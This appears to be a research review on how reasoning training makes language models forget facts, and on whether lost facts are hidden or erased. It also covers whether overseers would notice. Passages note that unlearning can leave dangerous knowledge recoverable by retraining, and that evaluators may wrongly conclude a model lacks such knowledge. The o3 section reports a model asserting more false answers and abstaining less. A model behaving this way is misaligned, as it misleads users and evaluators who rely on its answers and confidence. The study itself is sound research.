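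The six older tests cover programming, following instructions, common sense and multiple-choice knowledge, but not closed-book recall of the kind TriviaQA and PopQA measure. The closest evidence about stored knowledge comes from comparing how the models represent random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means training left the relations between the paragraphs unchanged, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56. This comparison doesn't test whether either model lost facts.

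### Two solutions at different distances

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The best one was the KL divergence between the original model and the trained one, measured on the new task:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are the probabilities that the original and the trained model give to output $y$.

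They studied this mainly in a small network that they could train hundreds of times. The network sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so for a picture of a 4, the answers "0", "2" and "8" are all correct. It has also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and the drop in its accuracy on those shows how much it forgets.

Many different networks can do this task equally well. In the made-up example below, a network shown an even digit is right 80% of the time at first, and two trained versions of it are both right 99% of the time.

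| | "0" | Each other even digit | Each odd digit | Accuracy | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 16% | 16% | 4% | 80% | 0 |
| Nearby solution | 19.8% | 19.8% | 0.2% | 99% | 0.43 |
| Distant solution | 95% | 1% | 0.2% | 99% | 2.09 |

SFT produces roughly the distant solution when every even digit is labelled "0" in training, one of the labellings Shenfeld and colleagues used. The task doesn't require that preference for "0", but the network has to change a great deal to acquire it.

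In the small network, forgetting followed the same curve against KL divergence under both methods, which explained 96% of the variation. Measures of how far the weights moved explained only 34 to 58%, which may be why Yao and colleagues found no link between the size of weight changes and lost knowledge. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation.

The best evidence that distance from the starting network matters more than the training method comes from a further test by Shenfeld and colleagues. They identified the correct labels closest to the starting network's own predictions and trained on them with SFT. The network forgot less than it did under reinforcement learning.

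### Why a model's own answers keep it close

The starting network in the table gives each of the answers "0", "2", "4", "6" and "8" 16% of the time. Reinforcement learning rewards all five equally, so each should rise towards 20%. Training on labels from an outside source can shift the network towards any answers, depending on the labels.

Shenfeld and colleagues put this more formally. Sampling from a model and keeping only the correct answers gives the distribution closest to that model among all distributions that are always correct. They prove that repeating this step leads to the perfect solution nearest the starting point. The proof measures KL in the opposite direction from the formula above and requires conditions that neural networks don't strictly meet, so it explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee an outcome.

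Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT in making wrong answers less likely, which might have explained why it causes less forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the two differences separately on the chemistry task. A model trained to imitate only its own correct answers, with new ones sampled as training went on, kept its old abilities about as well as one trained with full reinforcement learning. A model trained on right and wrong answers from another source forgot about as much as one trained with SFT. The source of the data therefore seems to matter more than the use of wrong answers.

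Imitation may cause forgetting partly because the model also learns the demonstrator's style. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple classifier and shows that fitting this style can disturb its old predictions even when every demonstration is correct.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with four Llama and Qwen models. They trained each model on one new task and measured the average change in its performance on others, including mathematics and safety tests. The SFT examples came from a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Countdown is an arithmetic game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target.

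| Model | New task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain | Reinforcement learning: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
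| Qwen2.5-7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

All figures are percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement. These runs included a KL penalty, so Chen and colleagues repeated them without it. The trade-off stayed about the same except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. They also tried an older algorithm that doesn't compare each attempt with others in its group. Llama's gain on Countdown shrank from 60.4 points to 7.5, but the training still caused no forgetting. Training on the model's own data is therefore most likely what protects against forgetting.

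To avoid heavy forgetting, the model must also train on answers it wrote fairly recently. In one variant of SFT, the model imitated correct answers that it had written before training began, and it forgot a lot. When it instead imitated new answers that it wrote at the start of each pass through the problems, it forgot little or nothing.

After Qwen2.5-1.5B learned MMLU by imitating its own old correct answers, it lost 14.0 points on other tasks. Its KL divergence from the starting model was 3.0, compared with 0.4 after reinforcement learning. This is a puzzle for the theory, because a model's own correct answers are samples from the nearest perfect solution, so imitating them should be almost harmless, as it was in the digit network. One possible reason is that Chen and colleagues sampled only five answers per problem. So few long texts represent a distribution poorly, and repeated passes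 may teach the model those particular texts.

### Behaviour that collapses and behaviour that drifts

The usual intuition about the two methods predicts the opposite result, that reinforcement learning should lose more old behaviour than SFT. SFT minimises KL(target‖model), which heavily penalises the model for giving little probability to outputs that are common under the target. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(model‖target), which is called "mode-seeking" because the model can concentrate on one peak of the target and give little probability to the rest.

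Chen and colleagues explored this with bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model was a single curve that had to move from old to new, mode-seeking training did more damage, as intuition suggests. Once the model had learned the new task, its overlap with the old curve had fallen by 0.70 under mode-seeking training and by 0.64 under imitation. When the model had two curves, mode-seeking training moved one to the new task and left the other almost in place. Imitation at a high learning rate drew probability away from the old curve, and overlap fell by 0.12. A language model has many behaviours, so the two-curve case is probably the better comparison. But mode-seeking training also began to damage the old curve when the new task lay further from where the model started.

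*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves theorems that formalize this picture. Its model produces old behaviour with probability $\beta$ and new behaviour otherwise. The model can forget by collapse, where $\beta$ falls to zero while its version of the old behaviour stays accurate, or by drift, where that version becomes distorted.

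SFT on new data alone causes collapse. If the two behaviours never overlap and the model already represents both perfectly, the training loss is

$$\ln\frac{1}{1-\beta}$$

The loss is 0.69 when $\beta$ is 0.5, 0.11 when $\beta$ is 0.1, and zero only when the old behaviour has vanished ($\beta = 0$). If a tenth of the training data shows the old behaviour, the loss is lowest when $\beta$ is 0.1 instead of 0.

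For reinforcement learning, they assume a target in which the old behaviour keeps a share $\alpha$. The best solution then has $\beta=\alpha$, so the old behaviour's share does not collapse. Drift is also small if the old and new behaviours are far apart. For two bell curves $\delta$ standard deviations apart, their overlap bounds the pull on the old behaviour. This overlap is $e^{-\delta^2/8}$, or about 0.61 when $\delta=2$ and 0.0003 when $\delta=8$. The result resembles Kaplan and colleagues' finding that new facts mostly disturb old facts similar to them.

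The distinction is useful because collapse looks like an access failure and drift looks like overwriting. But the result is a weak defence of reinforcement learning on mathematics, because it assumes a target that keeps the old behaviour, and a reward for correct algebra does not measure whether the model still recalls birthplaces. The theory also assumes that old and new behaviour compete for the same probability, whereas a language model produces separate distributions for a trivia question and an algebra problem.

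Small batches can cause forgetting even when the training target is right. If 1% of the model's samples show the old behaviour, a batch of 64 contains none of it about 53% of the time, and the update then optimises only for the new behaviour. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan propose mixing in some old examples. When a model is trained on mathematics alone, practically every batch lacks trivia.

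### How much depends on the learning rate

The most serious challenge to the claim is that researchers may have run SFT too aggressively. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated the worst case in the table above, in which Llama-3.1-8B was trained on MMLU and lost 38.5 points elsewhere. With a different learning rate and batch size, SFT matched the gain from reinforcement learning and caused essentially no loss. On a tool-use task with Qwen2.5-7B, gentler settings lowered accuracy on the new task by about one point but preserved nine more points on older tests.

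Chen and colleagues found that a smaller learning rate fell short on the new task even with more passes, but they showed this for only one smaller value. The criticism applies less to Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison, because they searched over many settings. But their lowest learning rate for SFT on language models was $10^{-5}$, and a lower one might have narrowed the gap.

Training on a model's own outputs still seems to make it easier to learn a new task without losing old abilities. Joshi, Srebro and Malach compared SFT with self-distillation, in which the model writes an answer and then learns from a copy of itself that has seen a worked solution. After tuning for both gain and retention, the two methods performed similarly on chemistry and tool use. On bar exam questions, self-distillation gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. Self-distillation isn't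 reinforcement learning, but both train the model on its own outputs, which is supposedly what protects old abilities.

KL divergence also predicts forgetting less reliably here than it did in the digit network. Across Chen and colleagues' smaller models, its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52. Qwen2.5-1.5B had a KL divergence of 34.9 after learning Countdown by reinforcement learning, yet lost only 0.9 points on other tasks. After learning MMLU from its old answers, it had a divergence of only 3.0 but lost 14.0 points. KL divergence therefore can't be used to compare forgetting across tasks, and it can be misleading even within one task. When the same model learned MMLU by imitating the larger Llama instead, its divergence was higher (9.2) but it lost fewer points (11.9).

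*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, but each comparison includes only six models. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning preserved more of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's internal circuits than SFT did, but taught the new task more slowly. Its measurements also suggest that KL divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting.

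### The models that lost trivia without a teacher

The favourable results for reinforcement learning don't directly contradict the TriviaQA losses, because neither Shenfeld and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested closed-book recall. Yao and colleagues' comparison includes two reasoning models built from Qwen2.5-32B, one trained with reinforcement learning and the other by distillation. The reinforcement learning model did worse on both fact tests. Different developers trained the two models on different data, without matching their gains, so this is weak evidence about the methods themselves, but it does show that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee better retention of facts.

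One possible explanation for the larger losses is the starting point. DeepMath-Zero and the reasoning model made from MiMo-7B began as pretrained models, while Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues started with models already trained to answer users. A pretrained model has to learn to answer users as well as to reason, and the simulations suggest that more distant targets cause more forgetting. The lack of a KL penalty could also let the model move further from its starting point.

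But starting from a pretrained model and using no KL penalty don't always cause a large loss. Damani and colleagues did both, with the same pretrained Qwen2.5-7B as DeepMath-Zero. After ordinary reinforcement learning on 15,000 mathematics problems, average accuracy rose slightly on five other tests, including TriviaQA and SimpleQA. After training on HotpotQA, the average over six other tests also rose slightly. A 20-point fall on TriviaQA would have lowered that average by 3.3 points, so gains on the other five tests would have had to more than offset it. Ablations by Chen and colleagues also suggest that the KL penalty makes little difference, at least in runs of about two passes through the data.

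Longer training could plausibly cause more knowledge loss, but there is little direct evidence that it does. Yao and colleagues call for studies that control the number of updates. When the Olmo developers ran reinforcement learning for about three times as long, their largest reasoning model lost only one more point on PopQA. But that model had 32 billion weights and had already been through SFT. A small pretrained model without SFT might change more over a long run.

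There is better evidence that some of the lost points come from faults in how the model answers rather than from lost facts. Repetition and final answers that don't match the reasoning could account for some of DeepMath-Zero's fall. Yao and colleagues saw neither problem in the Qwen model it was trained from, and they suspect that the instability of reinforcement learning caused both. Joshi, Srebro and Malach found a similar pattern after SFT. Most of the losses were on tests that require the model to write out an answer, while multiple-choice scores stayed comparatively stable.

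The way each study tested its pretrained models could also skew its comparison. Yao and colleagues gave theirs worked examples, which can raise a model's score a good deal, as they did in tests by Harmon and colleagues. The examples probably raised the "before" scores, so the comparison could exaggerate a loss of facts. In Damani and colleagues' study, the pretrained model had to give both an answer and its confidence in that answer. It may have had trouble with the format, so that comparison could hide a loss.

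Reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretrained model doesn't always lower factual accuracy. DeepSeek's R1-Zero was trained this way, without SFT, and still beat the ordinary chat model V3 on SimpleQA. But R1-Zero is far larger than a 7-billion-parameter model, so its result doesn't show that a model of that size would avoid losses. The small models' losses most likely come from a combination of unstable answers, favourable baselines and some real loss of recall, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

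Evidence that SFT lowers scores on tests that include factual recall is also limited. Damani and colleagues gave one model a short SFT warm-up before training it on mathematics with the reward that includes confidence. The pretrained model wrote the solutions for the 500 warm-up examples, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the discussions of uncertainty. Accuracy on the other tests then dropped significantly, whereas training with the same reward but no warm-up caused no such drop. They suggest catastrophic forgetting as a possible cause. So few examples might cause forgetting at a high learning rate, but the result comes from one training recipe.

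Harmon and colleagues' broader comparison shows little difference between imitation and reinforcement learning. QwQ-32B, whose training included reinforcement learning, forgot about as much as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was trained by imitation alone. However, the comparison relies mostly on multiple-choice questions.

### An experiment that would settle it

A fair test would start with one pretrained model, such as Qwen2.5-7B, and one set of mathematics problems. Researchers would train some copies to imitate a teacher's traces, others to imitate their own correct traces, rewritten at each pass, and the rest by reinforcement learning, with and without a KL penalty. They would try several learning rates for each method, save checkpoints throughout, and compare the factual knowledge of checkpoints that are equally accurate on new mathematics problems.

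The researchers would ask the same TriviaQA and PopQA questions at every checkpoint, including the first. Each model would answer once with a trace and once with only a short reply, with and without worked examples. The researchers would count unfinished and self-contradictory answers separately, record which individual answers changed from right to wrong, and measure KL divergence on the mathematics and factual questions.

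If the source of the data matters most, copies trained to imitate their own fresh traces should keep about as many facts as copies trained by reinforcement learning, and more than copies trained to imitate the teacher. If the losses come mainly from reasoning traces that go wrong, they should shrink when the model gives only a short reply. If long training causes the losses, reinforcement learning should do little harm at first, and the losses should keep growing after accuracy in mathematics has levelled off.

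## Whether the missing facts are gone or only hidden

Suppose that before reasoning training a model correctly says Zijah Sokolović was born in Sarajevo, but afterwards it names another town. Researchers can't tell from an ordinary question whether training damaged the stored fact or only made it harder to reach, but they can look for it in other ways. At least some of these tests should bring the fact out if it is only hidden, but if training has overwritten it, the model should do no better on it than on a comparable fact it never learned.

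It is easier to show that a fact survives than that it is gone, because one success that luck can't explain shows that the weights still hold the fact, while a failure may only mean that the test was too weak to find it.

### The original passage and repeated sampling

Researchers could also run, before and after training, the passage test that Calderon and colleagues used to measure encoding, using the facts a model has stopped giving. The trained model should still complete most of the passages if it has only lost access to the facts, but should fail on those too if training overwrote them. Because a passage can give the answer away, researchers could also replace the subject with an invented name. If the model still completes the passage with "Sarajevo", the surrounding text was enough to produce the answer.

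An easier variant measures the probability the model assigns to the original statement, without asking it to produce the answer. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) uses this measure to argue that a model still held some invented facts it could no longer access. The paper acknowledges that the evidence is indirect, because it uses only one statement per fact and does not show that anyone could recover the answers.

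Another approach is to ask the same question hundreds or thousands of times. A hidden fact should keep turning up at a low rate, while an overwritten one should appear no more often than it would by guessing, so the rate has to be compared with a guessing baseline. If "Sarajevo" appears in 3 of 1,000 answers about Sokolović, and just as often in answers about other people with similar names, the model is probably guessing from the name.

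### Recognising the answer

A model may be able to pick out an answer it can't produce. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions. Its scores on open questions fell from 65.0% to 44.0% on TriviaQA and from 19.3% to 11.6% on PopQA, while its accuracy on non-medical multiple-choice questions from MMLU rose slightly. Because these tests cover different facts, the researchers also wrote multiple-choice versions of a set of TriviaQA questions. On this set, accuracy fell from 63.1% to 43.8% on the open questions but barely changed on the multiple-choice versions.

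That result fits the access view, but most of the failures seem to have had little to do with memory. The researchers examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning and incorrectly afterwards, and attributed 77.3% of the failures to the format or length of the response, which an exact-match scorer penalises. Harmon and colleagues found similar failures in models trained on code.

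A model can also recognize the right answer after its memory of a fact has weakened seriously. Suppose there are 200 possible countries, and training has pushed the right one from first place to fifth in the model's ranking. The model now answers the open question wrongly. But if a multiple-choice version offers the right country and three random others, the model has a 94% chance of choosing correctly, because the four countries it ranks higher will usually not be among the options. A model that has lost the fact completely will still be right a quarter of the time by chance.

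### Reading the answer from internal activations

Some researchers examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, instead of its answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) did this with three ordinary chat models of 7 to 9 billion weights. They used about 1,700 questions on who wrote a book, who married whom, which company made a product and which label released a record. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one by hand if it had not appeared.

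They then trained a probe to estimate, from the model's activations for a question and a candidate answer, whether the answer is right. The training questions were separate from the test questions. To measure knowledge of a question $q$, they took every pair of a right answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde a$, and counted how often a scoring method $S$ ranked the right one higher:

$$K_q=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbf{1}\{S(q,a)>S(q,\tilde a)\}$$

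Here $\Omega$ is the set of all such pairs. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, presumably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The two right answers and four wrong ones formed eight pairs. Gemma's own probabilities ranked three of them correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

The probe beat every method based on the model's output probabilities, for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its average advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For about 9% of questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. So even 1,000 samples can miss a fact the model has stored.

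A probe's score can also reflect general plausibility rather than knowledge. In the Volvo example, both right answers repeat a word from the question, so a probe that favoured such answers would do well even if the model had stored nothing about the bus. But if a question had 50 wrong answers, a probe with no information would rank the right one first only about 2% of the time, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the 9%.

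Probes can miss stored facts too. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, note that probes fail on some models from which carefully written prompts can still extract the supposedly missing facts. A probe reads only the activations the network computes for a particular input, and a stored fact may not affect them. A study comparing a model before and after training would also need a separately trained probe for each version, because training may change how the activations represent a fact without removing the fact.

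Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained probes on two reasoning models, a type that *Inside-Out* did not test. The probes read the activations between the reasoning trace and the answer. They predicted well which questions a model could answer, but were much worse at distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. For such pairs, they ranked the right answer higher about 65% of the time, roughly the same as counting how often each answer appeared. A probe that predicts success on a question may therefore be little help in determining whether the model has the missing fact.

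### Retraining on some of the lost facts

One way to test whether facts are hidden or gone is to retrain the model on them and count the steps until it gives them again. Hidden facts should return quickly, much as people often relearn a forgotten subject faster than they first learned it. Overwritten facts should take about as long as new ones. Deeb and Roger point out that there is no reliable baseline for what counts as quick, and that retraining on a fact may simply teach it again.

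Researchers avoid the second problem by retraining the model on some of the lost facts and testing it on others. The facts must be independent, so that learning one doesn't help the model work out another. If the model recovers facts that were left out of the retraining, they must have been in the weights. Deeb and Roger used this test on "unlearning" methods, which developers use to remove dangerous or private information from a model. They had Llama 3 8B unlearn sets of facts such as the years of historical events, retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on another 157. Accuracy recovered to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining.

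That ratio somewhat overstates the recovery because the questions were multiple-choice. If the original model scored 60% and the retrained one 53%, the ratio would be 88%. But guessing among four options scores 25%, so the retrained model would have recovered 28 of the original's 35 points above chance, which is still 80% of the knowledge.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, found a similar effect without trying to make a model forget. They trained a small model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. When they retrained it on half of the old questions, it answered nearly all of the other half correctly. When they did the same retraining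 after the fine-tuning had finished, it still answered 96% of the other half correctly. They call this spurious forgetting, because the model keeps its knowledge but loses the ability to apply it to the task.

The retraining data need not include the lost facts. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on obscure facts that it had probably never seen. They then tested it on questions about common facts of other kinds, all of which it had got wrong three times before training, and it answered 10.1% correctly. Some improvement is likely by luck when the questions are ones a model has just failed, but supervised fine-tuning on the same data raised accuracy on these questions to only about 1%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the model regaining access to facts it already stored, though nobody had shown that it could once recall them.

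The retraining may restore a way of answering rather than individual memories. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned facts return after training on examples in the same format about different people or things, but not after training on the same subjects in a different format. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) finds that training on unrelated material mostly reverses the change in the weights that caused the loss. A researcher who retrains in the wrong format could therefore conclude that a hidden fact is gone.

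A model may also fail to relearn facts because it is badly damaged overall. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), some unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B recovered little because their general behaviour had collapsed, so their low recovery does not show whether the particular facts were gone. A before-and-after study should therefore check that the model can still learn new facts at a normal rate.

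Unlearning is also a poor stand-in for reasoning training. Its methods deliberately suppress particular answers, so their return is unsurprising once something lifts the suppression. Training on mathematics does not target particular answers, and its side effects could be easier or harder to reverse.

### Restoring the old prompt or the old weights

Fine-tuning may change which task a model applies to a prompt. Chen, Wang and colleagues report that Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, argue that a fine-tuned model tends to treat a prompt as an instance of its new task, which suppresses older abilities. A model trained on algebra might then treat a question about a birthplace as a problem to solve step by step. If so, a prompt that makes the old task unmistakable should bring the fact back, whereas no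 prompt would if training had overwritten it.

When Chen, Wang and colleagues tried this on their 300 failures, adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered 90% of the answers. This is strong evidence that the facts survived, because the examples were about other subjects and could only demonstrate how to answer, not supply the missing facts.

A failed prompt is only weak evidence that a fact is gone. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning reduced Yi-6B's score on the material it was meant to forget from 78.9 to 0. Rephrased questions and prompts designed to get around safeguards raised the score to only 0.03, and five worked examples did not restore the knowledge either. But retraining brought the score back to 78.2.

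Another way to test whether the missing facts are only hidden is to restore some of the weights to their values before fine-tuning. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) reports that fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-3-8B answered factual questions better after researchers restored 20% of their weights. But the restored weights may themselves contain the lost facts. Restoring all the weights, for example, would bring back every fact, even if training had erased it. The test can show that facts were hidden only if the restored part is too small or too simple to contain them.

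Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, come closer to meeting that condition. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, on new facts until it lost many old ones. The change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each of which can push the matrix's output in only one direction. When they removed the largest pattern from each matrix, most of the old facts came back. Removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. One pattern per matrix could hardly hold many separate facts, so the old facts must have survived in the rest of the weights.

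### An invented example

This example uses an imaginary model and made-up numbers. It starts with 100 facts that the model reliably gave before reasoning training but misses afterwards. Researchers apply the tests in the order shown and count each fact only under the first test that recovers it.

| Test | Facts | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the old format | 30 | The way the model answers has changed |
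| 1,000 samples, compared with guessing | 15 | Recall has become weaker |
| Original passage | 15 | Recall now depends on the original context |
| Retraining on other lost facts | 10 | The fact is stored, but none of the prompts reached it |
| Choosing among four options | 12 | Some trace remains, or the model guessed |
| None of these | 18 | Unknown |

Of the 30 facts that reach the multiple-choice test, the model picks the right option for 12, but some of those will be lucky guesses. If it recognises $k$ of the facts and guesses on the others, then $k+(30-k)/4=12$, so $k$ is 6. There is no sign that the other 24 survived.

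The researchers should also run the sampling, passage and retraining tests on a plausible wrong answer to each question, chosen in advance. If the tests produced 5% of these wrong answers, about 38 of the 40 recovered facts would be real recoveries, and 68 of the 100 facts would still be in the weights in a form that prompts or retraining can reach.

This pattern would justify concluding that training hid most of the missing facts rather than erasing them, and that nearly a third of the apparent loss was a change in how the model answers. The other 24 facts could not be called erased on this evidence alone. Erasure would be more plausible if facts the model still answers correctly passed nearly every test, because the tests would then seem able to detect intact facts. If 85 of the 100 facts failed every test under the same conditions, overwriting would be the better explanation for most of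 the loss.

### Why the two explanations overlap

Suppose a model gives the right answer once in 10,000 samples. The fact may be stored, but it is lost for most purposes, because someone would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the right answer and would still not know which answer to believe. That rate may not show that the fact is stored, since a model choosing at random among 10,000 towns would be right just as often.

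A strict definition of "gone" doesn't help much. Deeb and Roger propose that a fact is absent only if the weights would not be predictably different had the fact been different. By this definition, a model has lost the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 only if its weights give no evidence of whether the year was 1948 or 1949. Partial damage would rarely remove all such evidence, so very few facts would count as gone, and many would count as present even though nobody could ever get the model to produce them.

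Damage to a stored fact can also make it inaccessible. In the memory model of Kaplan and colleagues, a new fact can make Greece rank above Italy for Milan. One could call this overwriting, because the matrix has changed, or an access failure, because Milan's own entry is still there.

Palit and colleagues show that a single course of training can produce both kinds of loss. In their model, the key $k_i$ that represents a subject has a part $\mu$ that all subjects share and a part $e_i$ of its own:

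$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much the subjects have in common. When the model trains on new facts, the internal representation $h_a$ of each old fact moves at approximately the rate

$$\dot h_a=-\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average error signal from the new facts. If the new answers all belong to one group, their errors push in a similar direction and every old fact moves the same way. If the answers are spread widely, the errors largely cancel.

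Suppose the model is asked which country Milan is in and gives Italy a made-up score of 3, Japan 2 and Spain 1. It then learns many facts whose answers are all Asian countries. If the common shift adds 2 to every Asian country's score, Japan leads with 4 and the model answers incorrectly. Italy is still ahead of Spain, though, and subtracting the shift restores the right answer. Training also moves each old fact slightly in its own direction. These smaller movements accumulate, and no single correction can undo them.

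Both effects appeared in a small transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. Its recall of the old facts collapsed, then partly recovered as it learned the new ones, even though it never saw the old facts again. After that, its recall slowly declined. When the researchers subtracted the common part of the change in its scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. A test halfway through training could therefore show a large loss that further training would partly reverse.

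Recovery is not guaranteed. OLMo 2 1B recovered old facts when the new ones were about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages, but not when they were about real products and their manufacturers. According to the researchers, the kind of product helps predict the kind of manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful and training never reverses it. Removing one pattern from each matrix showed that the old facts were still in the weights, but continued training would not have brought them back, and to a user the loss would have looked the same as erasure.

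Asking what it takes to recover a fact is therefore more useful than asking whether it is gone. The problem is small if a clearer prompt recovers the fact, but if only retraining does, the fact is lost to anyone who can't change the model's weights.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have given the same model a set of tests like these before and after reasoning training. Zheng and colleagues, Palit and colleagues, and Chen, Wang and colleagues made before-and-after comparisons, but of models that learned new facts or medical exam questions.

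The closest evidence comes from Xi and colleagues, who compared Qwen3-14B, a released reasoning model, with a student made by fine-tuning the corresponding pretrained model on Qwen3-14B's traces. Each model answered 1,000 TriviaQA questions ten times, and the researchers counted how many of the ten traces for each question mentioned the right answer. They made the same comparison for Ministral-3-8B, another reasoning model.

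Xi and colleagues conclude that post-training makes marginal facts harder to retrieve but does not remove knowledge. If the released models' fuller training had erased firmly stored facts, then for many questions the right answer should appear in all ten of the student's traces and in none of the released model's. This happened for one Qwen question and three Ministral questions. More often, the answer appeared in some of the student's traces and in none of the released model's, as it did for 22 Qwen questions and 48 Ministral questions.

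The comparison can't establish that, because the student had also learned to reason, by imitation, so it isn't the model from before reasoning training. Its training questions came from TriviaQA, which may have improved its recall of trivia. TriviaQA also contains few rare facts. Ten traces are too few to show that a fact is missing, since an answer with a 5% chance of appearing in each trace would be absent from all ten about 60% of the time.

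Researchers could run a better comparison with existing models, since DeepMath-Zero, which lost 20 points on TriviaQA, and the Qwen model it came from are both available. They could take the questions that only the Qwen model answers correctly and use them to run each of these tests on DeepMath-Zero, starting with a prompt that asks for a short answer in the old format.

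## Whether overseers lose something they rely on, and whether they would notice

People rely on a model's factual behaviour in at least four ways. Users decide which answers to check based on the model's stated confidence, and they look elsewhere when it answers "I don't know". Evaluators test a model's knowledge before its release, and may conclude from failed answers that it lacks dangerous knowledge. Developers rely on it to refuse harmful requests, as they trained it to do. Reasoning training could make the model less reliable in any of these ways while its scores in mathematics and code keep rising.

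### Confidence and admissions of ignorance

Stated confidence helps a user only if it tends to be lower for wrong answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, and a user has time to check only the 30 with the lowest confidence. If those are the 30 wrong answers, the user finds every error. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, the user finds about nine, the same as by checking 30 at random.

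It is uncertain whether reasoning training pushes models in that direction. Ordinary reinforcement learning made confidence less informative in most of Lee and Lee's experiments but more informative in Fan and colleagues'. There is somewhat better evidence that models abstain less. Kirichenko and colleagues found this in two distilled models and after the last stage of Tülu 3's training, but the drop was mostly on defective questions rather than on questions about facts the models didn't know.

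Some users judge an answer by the explanation that comes with it. In Jiang and colleagues' medical experiment, distillation raised both the student model's exam accuracy and the share of its reasoning steps that were false. A doctor who trusted the explanations more because the exam results had improved would have been mistaken.

### OpenAI's o3

The best-known case of a model that guessed more than its predecessor is o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025 with the smaller o4-mini. Their system card, which describes OpenAI's tests of the models, compares both with o1 on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, which tests publicly available facts about people (OpenAI, 2025).

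| Test | Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Neither (%) | Wrong, of those not right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 | 30 |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 | 80 |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 | 75 |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47 | 44 | 9 | 83 |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49 | 51 | 0 | 100 |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20 | 79 | 1 | 99 |

The system card gives the shares of right and wrong answers, and the last two columns follow from them if both are shares of all questions. The card doesn't make clear whether they are. It describes PersonQA as a test of accuracy on attempted answers, but right and wrong answers would then add up to about 100% for every model, and for o1 they add up to 63%. Accuracy may instead be a share of all questions and the hallucination rate a share of attempted ones, in which case o1 left about 44% of the PersonQA questions unanswered and o3 about 12%. On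 either reading, o3 left far fewer questions unanswered than o1.

Out of every 100 PersonQA questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1 did, with 12 more right and 17 more wrong. This is what one would expect from a model that knows about as much as o1 but also answers when it is unsure. A model that had mainly lost knowledge should have got fewer right. About 41% of the additional answers were right, compared with 75% of o1's answers, presumably because o1 had declined the questions it was least sure of. OpenAI similarly says that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both true and false, but that the cause needs more research.

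These totals don't rule out that o3 lost some facts but gained more. They also don't show that reasoning training made o3 more likely to guess, because o1 was a reasoning model too and the card doesn't describe how the two models' training differed.

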